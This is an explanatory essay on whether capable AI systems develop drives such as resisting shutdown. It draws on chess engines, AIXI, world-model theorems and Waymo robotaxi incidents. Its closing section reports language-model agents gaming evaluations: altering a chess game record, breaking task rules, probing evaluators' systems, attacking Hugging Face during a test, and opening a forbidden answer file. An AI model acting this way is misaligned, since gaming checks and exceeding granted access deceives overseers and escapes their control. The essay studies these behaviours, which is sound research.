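The search scores only positions reached by chess moves. Keeping the plug in is not a chess move, so the search never scores it. Being unplugged doesn't count as a loss either, because no branch of the search includes it. A computer a thousand times faster would examine far more positions, but still only chess positions.

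Training wouldn't teach AlphaZero to avoid being switched off, because the program learns from the results of finished games. If someone cut the power halfway through a game, there would be no result to learn from.

Omohundro anticipates part of this objection. He expects almost every sufficiently powerful system to develop a strong drive to model itself, since it must understand its own workings before it can safely change them, and he says an intelligent machine would treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. But building a self-model is itself a sub-goal, which a program can adopt only if its search can represent the act of building one and predict that this will lead to more wins. His reasoning explains why a machine that already makes plans about the world would study itself, but not how a machine that plans only on a chessboard would begin to do so.

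### Whether chess programs have goals

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, rejects the argument for this reason. Its author holds that only the programmers have goals, but grants that talk of a program's goals can be useful. Even then, the author argues, a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities that people gave it to search, and the program by definition cannot step outside that set. Adding real-world tactics to the set would assume what the argument is meant to prove. It would be no surprise, for example, if a military drone that had learned chess killed its opponent.

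This answer works well for chess engines, whose programmers fixed the possibilities in advance, but less well for general systems, because people expand the possibilities, often without listing what they have added. When a company lets a language model write and run computer commands, for example, the possibilities include whatever those commands can do.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on an online forum, makes a different argument, about how a program's behaviour would carry over to new situations. A chess program does not seek out more games or bait weaker opponents into mistakes. If its opponent makes an illegal move, it neither claims the win nor cheats in return. "Trying to win" describes its choices among legal moves very well, but many objectives would produce the same choices, and only a few of them would amount to trying to win in the wider world. Training cannot favour those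 few, because it never rewards anything that happens off the board. Any part of the network that dealt with the outside world would waste capacity that the program could use for chess.

The post claims that a chess program does not know that successive boards belong to the same game, which is wrong for some engines. AlphaZero's input, for example, includes the seven previous boards. The main argument still holds, because those boards contain no information about the world outside the game.

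A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied to the post that chess programs do pursue goals, but are safe because they have so few possible outputs. People can list them all in advance and check that none is dangerous. AlphaZero has 4,672 encoded moves, while a program that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible outputs, far too many for anyone to check. The staff member had never heard a colleague claim that enough training would make a chess program dangerous, and guessed that most programs for proving theorems are safe too. On that view, Bostrom's conjecture machine is dangerous only if it can do much more than write the next line of a proof.

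The number of outputs matters less than their effects. A system with two outputs would be dangerous if one of them launched a missile, though its builders could easily find out which. Each chess move is harmless on its own because it only changes the position in a game.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argues for a broader connection between skill and goals. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he defines wanting "in the behaviorist sense". In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, regardless of what goes on inside the system. A blender does not want to blend apples, but people might start to say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and plugged itself in.

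Soares argues that long tasks in the real world require this kind of persistence, because surprises keep upsetting the plan and the system has to find another way to reach the same target. Such a system would treat a person who tries to shut it down as one more obstacle. He adds that the target may differ from the one its makers trained it to pursue, just as people invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for having descendants.

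By Soares's definition, a strong chess program shows some wanting, since it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays. But the definition depends on which obstacles count. The program responds only to its opponent's moves, and will do nothing if the opponent tips over the board, swaps two pieces or pulls the plug. Chess therefore shows that a system can plan far ahead without any wish to affect the world. Soares's claim is more plausible for tasks such as running an engineering project, where the obstacles include people, money and broken equipment.

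A later review of his post points out that the conclusion about shutdown depends on further assumptions. A system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to outweigh its other goals when they conflict. Its makers might design its goals so that they don't extend to fighting its operators, or people might keep humans in charge of long tasks instead of building fully autonomous systems.

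Although the two sides differ over the word "goal", they all accept, at least as a manner of speaking, that a chess program steers the game towards a win. The Utrecht author denies that its objective, predictions or actions extend beyond chess, but accepts that a program with a wider range of actions would find the tactics Omohundro describes. The MIRI staff member accepts that the program has a goal and denies only that it has dangerous actions. Soares expects the missing abilities to arrive together as systems get better at long tasks in the real world. *Chess bots do not have goals* disagrees with him and sees no reason why an objective learned in one setting should extend in a simple way to another.

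### What the argument would need

Omohundro's argument would apply to a real engine only if someone added a model that includes the machine itself, actions that affect the world, and an objective defined over the world. Adding these one at a time shows how much each contributes.

- **A model that includes the machine.** Suppose the program has a camera and can predict when its owner is about to unplug it. If it can only output chess moves and scores them only by the result of the game, the prediction makes no difference to its play.
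- **Actions that reach the world.** Suppose instead that the program controls a robot arm. Without a model that connects the arm to the plug, it has no reason to guard the plug and might knock it out by accident.
- **An objective defined over the world.** A program could have the objective of winning as many games as possible over the next year. If its search still covers only the current game, it will play much as before.

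A chess program is less predictable when it combines a good model of people with an objective that depends on them. For example, a program that tries to maximise the number of games it plays in a year, and can predict when its owner will get bored, might occasionally lose on purpose to keep the owner interested. All its outputs would still be legal chess moves, but they would affect the world through the owner. Restricting such a system to a short list of harmless outputs is therefore a weaker safeguard.

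The objective also has to refer to the right thing. Omohundro gives the example of a chess machine with an internal counter of games won. If its objective is to maximise the counter, it has no reason to play chess, because it can simply increase the number. This shortcut gains it nothing if its objective is to win actual games, so it would have a reason to keep playing. It would have a reason to stay on in either case.

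The three additions together make self-protection likely by default, though not certain. The designers could make shutdown part of what the machine values, or ensure that it would lose more by resisting than by being switched off.

### How an agent can plan well without representing itself

In standard theories of rational choice, it is normal for a program to plan brilliantly without any representation of itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and she is made of the same materials as everything else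 in it.

The best-developed theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. At step k it chooses its action by the rule

aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each "max" picks the best action at one step, and the sum after it covers every observation and reward that could follow. The bracket adds the rewards from now until the last step, m. The final sum covers every program q that would produce those observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. Each program is a possible environment, and its length in bits, ℓ(q), sets its weight, much as in Legg and Hutter's measure.

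For example, suppose two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI assigns the shorter one four times the probability. An action that earns 1 point in the first environment and nothing in the second is worth 0.8 on average, so AIXI chooses it over an action that earns half a point in both. The calculation resembles Deep Blue's search, except that AIXI takes a weighted average over environments instead of assuming the worst reply.

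AIXI's list of possible environments includes every one that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment on its list, so none of them can contain AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this to a world with two such agents. Each is part of the other's environment, so the true environment is missing from both lists, and the mathematical guarantees of good performance no longer apply.

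Even so, AIXI might act to keep a plug in its socket. One of its programs could describe a world in which every reward is zero after that plug comes out. If the evidence supported that program, AIXI's rule would favour actions that kept the plug in. AIXI would still have no representation of the fact that unplugging stops the calculation, because its formula treats the agent as choosing the best action until the last step. Self-protection therefore requires less self-knowledge than Omohundro's discussion of self-models suggests. The machine needs a model that connects the plug with its reward, but the model need not represent the plug as powering the machine's own planning.

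To plan improvements to itself, a system also needs a model of the world that includes itself. Demski and Garrabrant note that Alexei can treat himself as an indivisible atom that never changes, so he has no reason to think about changing how he thinks. Emmy is made of parts, so she can improve herself, but she has to work out which changes would really help and which would alter her goals. A chess engine is physically like Emmy, since it runs on a computer that people can unplug or upgrade. But its model of the world is like Alexei's, because it leaves out both the plug and the engine's own code, so the engine can't make plans about either.

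Including the agent in its own model creates new difficulties. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. To compare the two, it could calculate how much money it will have given each choice. The probability of a result B given an action A is P(A and B) / P(A). If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, the probability of taking the $5 is zero. The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent cannot use it to calculate how much money it would have if it took the $5.

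An agent that searches for logical proofs about its own behaviour can do worse and take the $5 because, given enough time, it proves that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. That statement is true only because the agent does not take the $10, since in logic anything follows from a false assumption. A chess engine avoids this problem because it treats its next move as a free choice and never predicts it as a fact. One response is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies a version of AIXI that does this and reports both positive and negative results.

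### Whether general competence requires a world model

Chess programs show that a narrow system can plan well while modelling almost nothing beyond the game. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a general system needs a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour can arise from direct interaction with the world, which serves as its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that counts against this view for agents that can achieve a wide range of long-term goals.

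The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- **The environment.** It has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- **The agent.** It observes the state completely and does not choose at random. Given a goal and the history so far, it outputs an action.
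- **The goals.** Each is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to repair a machine through a series of steps, or else find an engineer and raise the alarm.
- **Competence.** For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often.

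Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each other state. They show that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out these probabilities. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

An agent needs a more accurate model to be competent at longer goals. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the model's error is at most 0.25 when n is 10, 0.075 when n is 100 and 0.024 when n is 1,000. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one needs a model accurate to within 0.071 if it can pursue goals of 1,000 steps.

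In the proof, an examiner offers the agent choices. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed 70% of the time. The examiner gives it a goal that it can meet over 100 attempts either by pressing a left button first and then opening the door at most 50 times, or by pressing a right button first and then opening it more than 50 times. A competent robot presses the right button. If the examiner raises the threshold from 50 to 90, the robot presses the left one. By trying every threshold, the examiner finds that the robot switches buttons near 70, and so learns the probability of success from its choices alone. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, so the error bound depends on δ.

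The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent's goals concern only the state immediately after its first action, even perfect behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Roughly, an agent choosing between two doors needs to know only which is more likely to open, not how likely either is. An agent needs a model when it has to combine several steps.

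*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. The guarantee for random agents is weaker and holds only if they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. Cifuentes also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

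A chess program does not meet the theorem's conditions, because it has only one goal. Nobody can ask AlphaZero to move its king to a particular square and then lose a rook. A program that could achieve any such goal would need an accurate model of chess. The theorem would not require it to know anything about electricity, because a system only has to model the environment in which it is general. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that models represent different parts of the world at different levels of detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

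The theorem also establishes little about self-knowledge. Richens and colleagues state that it shows the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. Like Alexei, the agent in the theorem is a rule for choosing actions that stands outside the environment. Permanent shutdown also doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions, because the agent could never leave the "off" state.

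Rare events are another gap. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a shutdown, n is 100 and δ is 0.1. The permitted error is then about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so a competent agent could treat the shutdown as impossible.

Temporary interruptions are different, because an agent that runs long jobs on a server may have to cope with restarts, a limited budget and a deadline. If it succeeds at many goals that depend on these things, the theorem suggests that its behaviour must encode how they work, including which of its actions make an interruption more likely. The agent would then have some of the information Omohundro's argument requires, even if nobody had tried to teach it about itself.

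## Robotaxis: one task that needs broad knowledge of the world

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, only has to drive, but driving involves dealing with roadworks, police officers, floods and small children. Unlike a chess program, which plans only within its game, a robotaxi has to act in the physical world among people who don't take turns and sometimes break the rules. Robotaxis are therefore a good test of how much general knowledge a narrow system can need.

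The leading operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It offers driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts its driverless fleet at 4,488 vehicles.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* uses this example to explain why the company combines a fast and a slow way of interpreting a scene. The decision goes through five stages:

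1. Cameras record the scene, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves.
2. The sensor fusion encoder, which is the fast part, combines these readings over time. It produces a list of objects with descriptions, along with embeddings, long lists of numbers that hold further detail. At this stage the free lane may look safe to use.
3. The slower part is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then adjusted it with driving data. It may recognise the fire and send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn round.
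4. The world decoder receives the output of both parts. It predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car.
5. A separate validation layer checks the path, and the car steers and brakes to follow it.

The fourth stage is difficult because road users react to one another. Vanhoucke's *Foundation models For autonomous driving* presents one solution, a 2023 Waymo model named MotionLM. It treats a path as a sequence of small movements, much as a sentence is a sequence of words, and predicts each road user's next movement from what all of them have done so far. If a cyclist starts to pull out, for example, the prediction for the car behind changes too.

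The full-size models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo's engineers install a smaller network that they have trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. This training method is called distillation.

Vanhoucke also describes EMMA, a Waymo research model with a simpler design. A single large model based on Gemini receives the camera images, the car's recent motion and an instruction such as "turn left", and outputs the points the car should drive through. The system in Waymo's taxis is also trained as a whole, but it keeps an explicit record of objects and road features between the sensor input and the planned path. Waymo claims this record makes it possible to check the path for safety while the car is driving.

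The car's world model therefore covers the road layout, nearby objects and the likely movements of other road users, whereas a chess program's covers only the board. The vision-language model adds some knowledge not specific to driving, such as what a fire looks like and why to keep away from it.

### Practising rare events

Burning vehicles are too rare for the cars to learn about them from experience alone, so Waymo also trains and tests its software in a learned simulator. The company calls the simulator the "Waymo World Model", although it also uses "world model" for the driving system.

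Waymo built the simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar readings that match the images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the traffic, or change what the car does. For example, they can replay a real encounter to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the readings that a Waymo car's sensors would have produced.

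Inside the simulator, the driving software learns by reinforcement learning. A separate model, the critic, helps to judge how well it drives.

One of the simulator's demonstration scenes was a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. About two months later, a real Waymo car drove into a flood in Texas. The demonstration does not prove that Waymo had trained its cars to deal with floods. Even if it had, the training would have helped only if the critic had rewarded the right response. That response depends on the water's depth and speed, and the simulator can get both wrong even when the flood looks realistic.

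### Goals within a trip

The passenger chooses the destination. During the trip, the car can form sub-goals such as changing lanes, giving way, making a detour or pulling over. It can only choose how to drive, and cannot decide that a different destination would be better for the passenger.

Waymo trains its software to drive safely, comfortably and within the rules. Copying human drivers is not enough. Vanhoucke shows a traffic model, trained by imitation, that drove too close to pedestrians and to the vehicle in front. After further training on which of its outputs people would prefer, it gave way to pedestrians and stopped more like a human driver.

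Unlike a chess program, a robotaxi protects itself from physical damage by avoiding collisions. But engineers reward it directly for driving safely, so it doesn't need to work out that a wrecked taxi can't carry passengers. Waymo doesn't describe any longer-term objective, such as completing as many trips as possible in a year, that might give a car a reason to avoid being parked.

### Remote staff

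When the software has low confidence in its next move, it can send a question to a person. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time. They covered some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 each, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines.

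Waymo says that its remote assistance workers give advice and do not steer. Only a special team in the United States can move a car, and only after it has stopped (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds to or from those abroad. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 4.5 metres before its message reaches a centre abroad, and further before the answer arrives, so it must handle sudden emergencies by itself.

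Tesla gives its remote staff more control than Waymo, whose advisers supply a missing judgement while the software continues to drive. Tesla's staff can take over from the software and drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, the company told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, whose report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) covers seven companies.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot judge how much of a robotaxi's competence comes from people. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but federal investigators found that one of its cars illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

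### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes these comparisons with human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

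These are Waymo's own figures, and they count crashes regardless of fault. The first row amounts to about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes that caused injuries.

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver of a passenger vehicle in the areas where it operates, giving extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo also raised the human rate for reported injuries because the police never hear of an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo did not adjust the other two rows this way, which probably makes human drivers look safer there than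 they are.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and the crash reports are public, so others can repeat the calculation. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, and another in the paper's *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) found that the vast majority of incidents cause no injuries. Both are useful checks, but they rely on crashes that Waymo itself reported and don't compare its cars with human drivers.

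Raw crash counts are less informative because they don't account for mileage. Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), but Waymo also has by far the most robotaxis on the road.

Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on city streets. The evidence is much weaker for freeways, because the figures for human drivers exclude them. Crash statistics also don't count cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

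### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its software to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some first sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

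GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, reports nearly 1,600 robotaxi stops of two minutes or more. People had to remove about 60 cars from the road by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

A rise in requests can quickly overload such a system. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes one person a minute to handle. That would keep 25 people busy. If requests became five times as frequent, the company would need 125 people, far more than the 70 or so on duty.

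The cars already had the right rule for a dark signal but too little information about the wider situation. One dark signal might be a local fault or a camera error, but hundreds at once mean a power cut. Waymo considered the whole city and its emergency services when it told the fleet to pull over and park that day. It has since started sending its cars information about outages so they can cross intersections with less hesitation.

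### Floods

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater that swept it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. The company can carry out this kind of recall remotely, by changing the software or restricting its use.

Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, that the car detected water that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank.

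The car had detected the water, so the failure came after detection. The software may have misjudged the depth or treated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger, but the filing does not establish which. Waymo's immediate remedy was to keep cars away from places and weather with a higher flood risk, which reduces the danger but does not make the software better at judging water. Another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

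When a storm flooded San Francisco on 18 November, several Waymo robotaxis stopped in or near water and blocked other traffic. The city's mayor counted at least five stranded cars, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), and staff took half an hour to move one to the right-hand lane by remote control. Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area until the next day. It suspended service there again before more storms on 23 November, and in Los Angeles on 1 December.

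General caution would not solve both problems, since a car that stops at every large puddle obstructs traffic and one that never stops may be swept away. A human driver can judge how deep the water is by watching other vehicles go through, or by remembering that the road dips under a bridge. Waymo has not published enough to show how much of this its cars can do.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

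Waymo's cars first had trouble with freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, when they drove past ramp closure signs six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks.

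The "and/or" could cover two faults. A car might not recognise roadworks, which is a gap in its knowledge, or it might recognise them but enter anyway to avoid another hazard, which means its priorities are wrong. Training on more examples of cones might correct the first fault but not the second. Waymo's update was meant to address both, and all the affected cars had it by 29 June.

The incidents continued on 5 November, when three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban will last until the company proves it has corrected the problem, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways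 after construction zone incidents* explains. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued to operate on ordinary streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. It had already finished the update for hand signals but was still working on the one for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

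The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May. According to the filing, as described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a robotaxi stopped when an officer waved it to a halt. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Most drivers would understand that an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight. The software may not have kept a record of the order, or the clear view may have overridden that record.

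Waymo's cars have made a similar mistake with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus but drove on while its lights were still on or its stop sign was still out. Waymo updated the software, but most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations for this since March.

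Failures that return after a fix suggest that the engineers corrected particular situations without giving the cars a general understanding of what a closed road or an order to stop means. But Waymo's fleet grew over the same period, so its cars met more of these situations. Outsiders cannot tell whether the software is improving without knowing how often the cars handle them correctly.

### Whether driving requires general intelligence

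One argument that full self-driving requires general intelligence is that almost anything can happen on a road. Vanhoucke's list of rare events includes wandering toddlers, falling trees and a barbecue grill dropping off a truck. The right response often depends on facts about fire, water, children or police authority, and no training set can include every combination. On this argument, a car that could cope with every such event would need to understand the world about as well as a person does.

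Waymo's service is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles without a driver, yet they cannot do most of the things people can. They don't need to fully understand every rare event, because they can stop, get help from a person or stay off the road in bad conditions.

The failures show that these substitutes have limits. Stopping is dangerous on a freeway or in rising water. Remote staff can help with isolated problems but not with hundreds at once. Keeping the cars off the road always works, but it suspends the service.

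Whether "full" self-driving requires general intelligence therefore depends largely on what "full" means. The car industry's scale of automation distinguishes Level 4, which means driving without human help under set conditions, from Level 5, which means driving anywhere a person could. Waymo's Level 4 service shows that useful driverless transport does not require general intelligence, but it does not show whether Level 5 would.

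The pauses for storms are weak evidence of a gap between robotaxis and people, because people also stop driving in storms. The Los Angeles Times article *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash suspended work in parts of Los Angeles on 1 December. However, Uber was offering free rides to emergency shelters, which requires drivers to judge which roads are still safe.

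Freeways are better evidence of the gap. Before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. A year later the company had withdrawn the service because of closed lanes, which human drivers routinely handle.

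None of the known failures proves that the remaining problems need general intelligence. Better maps of roadworks, a way to measure water depth and a more reliable memory for orders might solve most of them. But Waymo's engineering suggests that driving data alone are not enough. The company uses Gemini to help interpret unusual scenes and Genie 3 to generate them, and it says that simulators trained only on road data learn from limited experience. Driving in more places and conditions probably requires increasingly broad knowledge, but not the ability to do other jobs.

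### General models inside a narrow product

A Waymo car cannot write essays or computer programs, even though part of its software learned from Gemini, which can. This is because the vision-language model's descriptions, reasons and text go to a decoder that produces driving actions and predictions, as a diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows. The general model improves the choice among driving actions without adding other kinds of action. For example, a sentence about a fire can change the car's route, but it cannot become an e-mail or a command to another computer.

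This limit comes from how engineers connected the parts. If they gave the same vision-language model access to a web browser, it could take many more kinds of action without further training, though it might use the browser badly. Knowing that a product contains part of a general model is therefore not enough to determine what the product can do, and lawmakers have to decide whether the model's breadth or the product's narrow purpose should count.

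Waymo retrains the software in a partly automatic loop. The critic searches records of real trips for poor driving, and the system generates better alternatives to use as training data. The new version then drives in the simulator, where the critic checks that the fault is gone. Waymo releases it only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Most of the driving data now come from the cars' own driverless trips, so the current software's driving helps to train later versions.

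The loop resembles recursive self-improvement in one way, which is that a better model can improve the tools for training and testing as well as the driving. This is possible because the driver, the simulator and the critic all derive from the same underlying model. They may also share its weaknesses, so a critic that misjudges floods could approve the driver's mistakes in them.

Waymo's staff design the models and decide which version goes on the road. The cars only drive, and cannot edit their own networks, choose training data or approve a release. Waymo has not published evidence that each round of training makes the next one faster or more productive. A better critic should find faults sooner, but the remaining faults will tend to be rarer and harder to find.

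## A language-model agent told to win at chess

Part of the software in a Waymo car learned from a general-purpose model, but engineers connected it so that it can affect only the driving. By contrast, in 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave general language models the narrow task of winning a game of chess and let them use a computer to do it. The models could write commands as well as moves, so they could do much more than play chess.

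### What the agents did

The agents' opponent was Stockfish, which plays far better than any language model. Some agents altered the record of the game instead of playing better. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025) reports this as specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose.

Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, gives the rates from the paper's August 2025 revision, which replace earlier figures reported in the press. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 interfered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally. The older o1-preview attempted to interfere in about 44 of 123 runs (36%). With that many runs, chance could move the o1-preview rate by eight or nine percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the gap between the two models.

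### Whether the set-up was fair

The researchers asked the agents to win against an opponent they could not beat by playing chess, so an agent that took the instruction literally could succeed only by other means. Ward accepts this, and writes that nothing malfunctioned because the models pursued the objective they had been given. Even so, someone who asks for a win at chess means a win by the rules, and a person who found the opponent too strong would normally lose or say so. The objection helps explain the behaviour, but it also suggests that people may have to tell an agent about limits they would never need to mention to a person.

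The experimenters gave the agents an opportunity to cheat by providing access to a computer's command line, which a chess player doesn't need. But companies give agents the same kind of access for ordinary office and programming work, and the experiment tested what agents do with it.

Tests with explicit rules give better evidence of whether the wording was to blame. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and an intended solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five broke the rules in some runs without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). AISI treats these as minimum figures because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

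Ambiguous instructions are therefore not the whole explanation. AISI's rates are much lower than o3's 88%, perhaps because the rules were clearer or because most of the tasks had a legitimate solution, but the models and tasks differ too much to tell. In one AISI task, which had no solution because of a configuration mistake, a model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The Decoder described the attack as an attempt to get a benchmark's solution. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, concluded instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

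The word "cheating" is also open to dispute because it suggests that the model recognised a rule and chose to break it. AISI says the label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. When its researchers later asked the models about their conduct, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often claimed it was permitted.

CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, provides a clearer case. Each task includes a file containing a ready-made answer, and the instructions do not forbid the model to use it. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on the test, one of Anthropic's Opus models failed seven times to design a protein and then found another agent's finished calculations. The model wrote that it should not look at them or copy them, then immediately opened the file.

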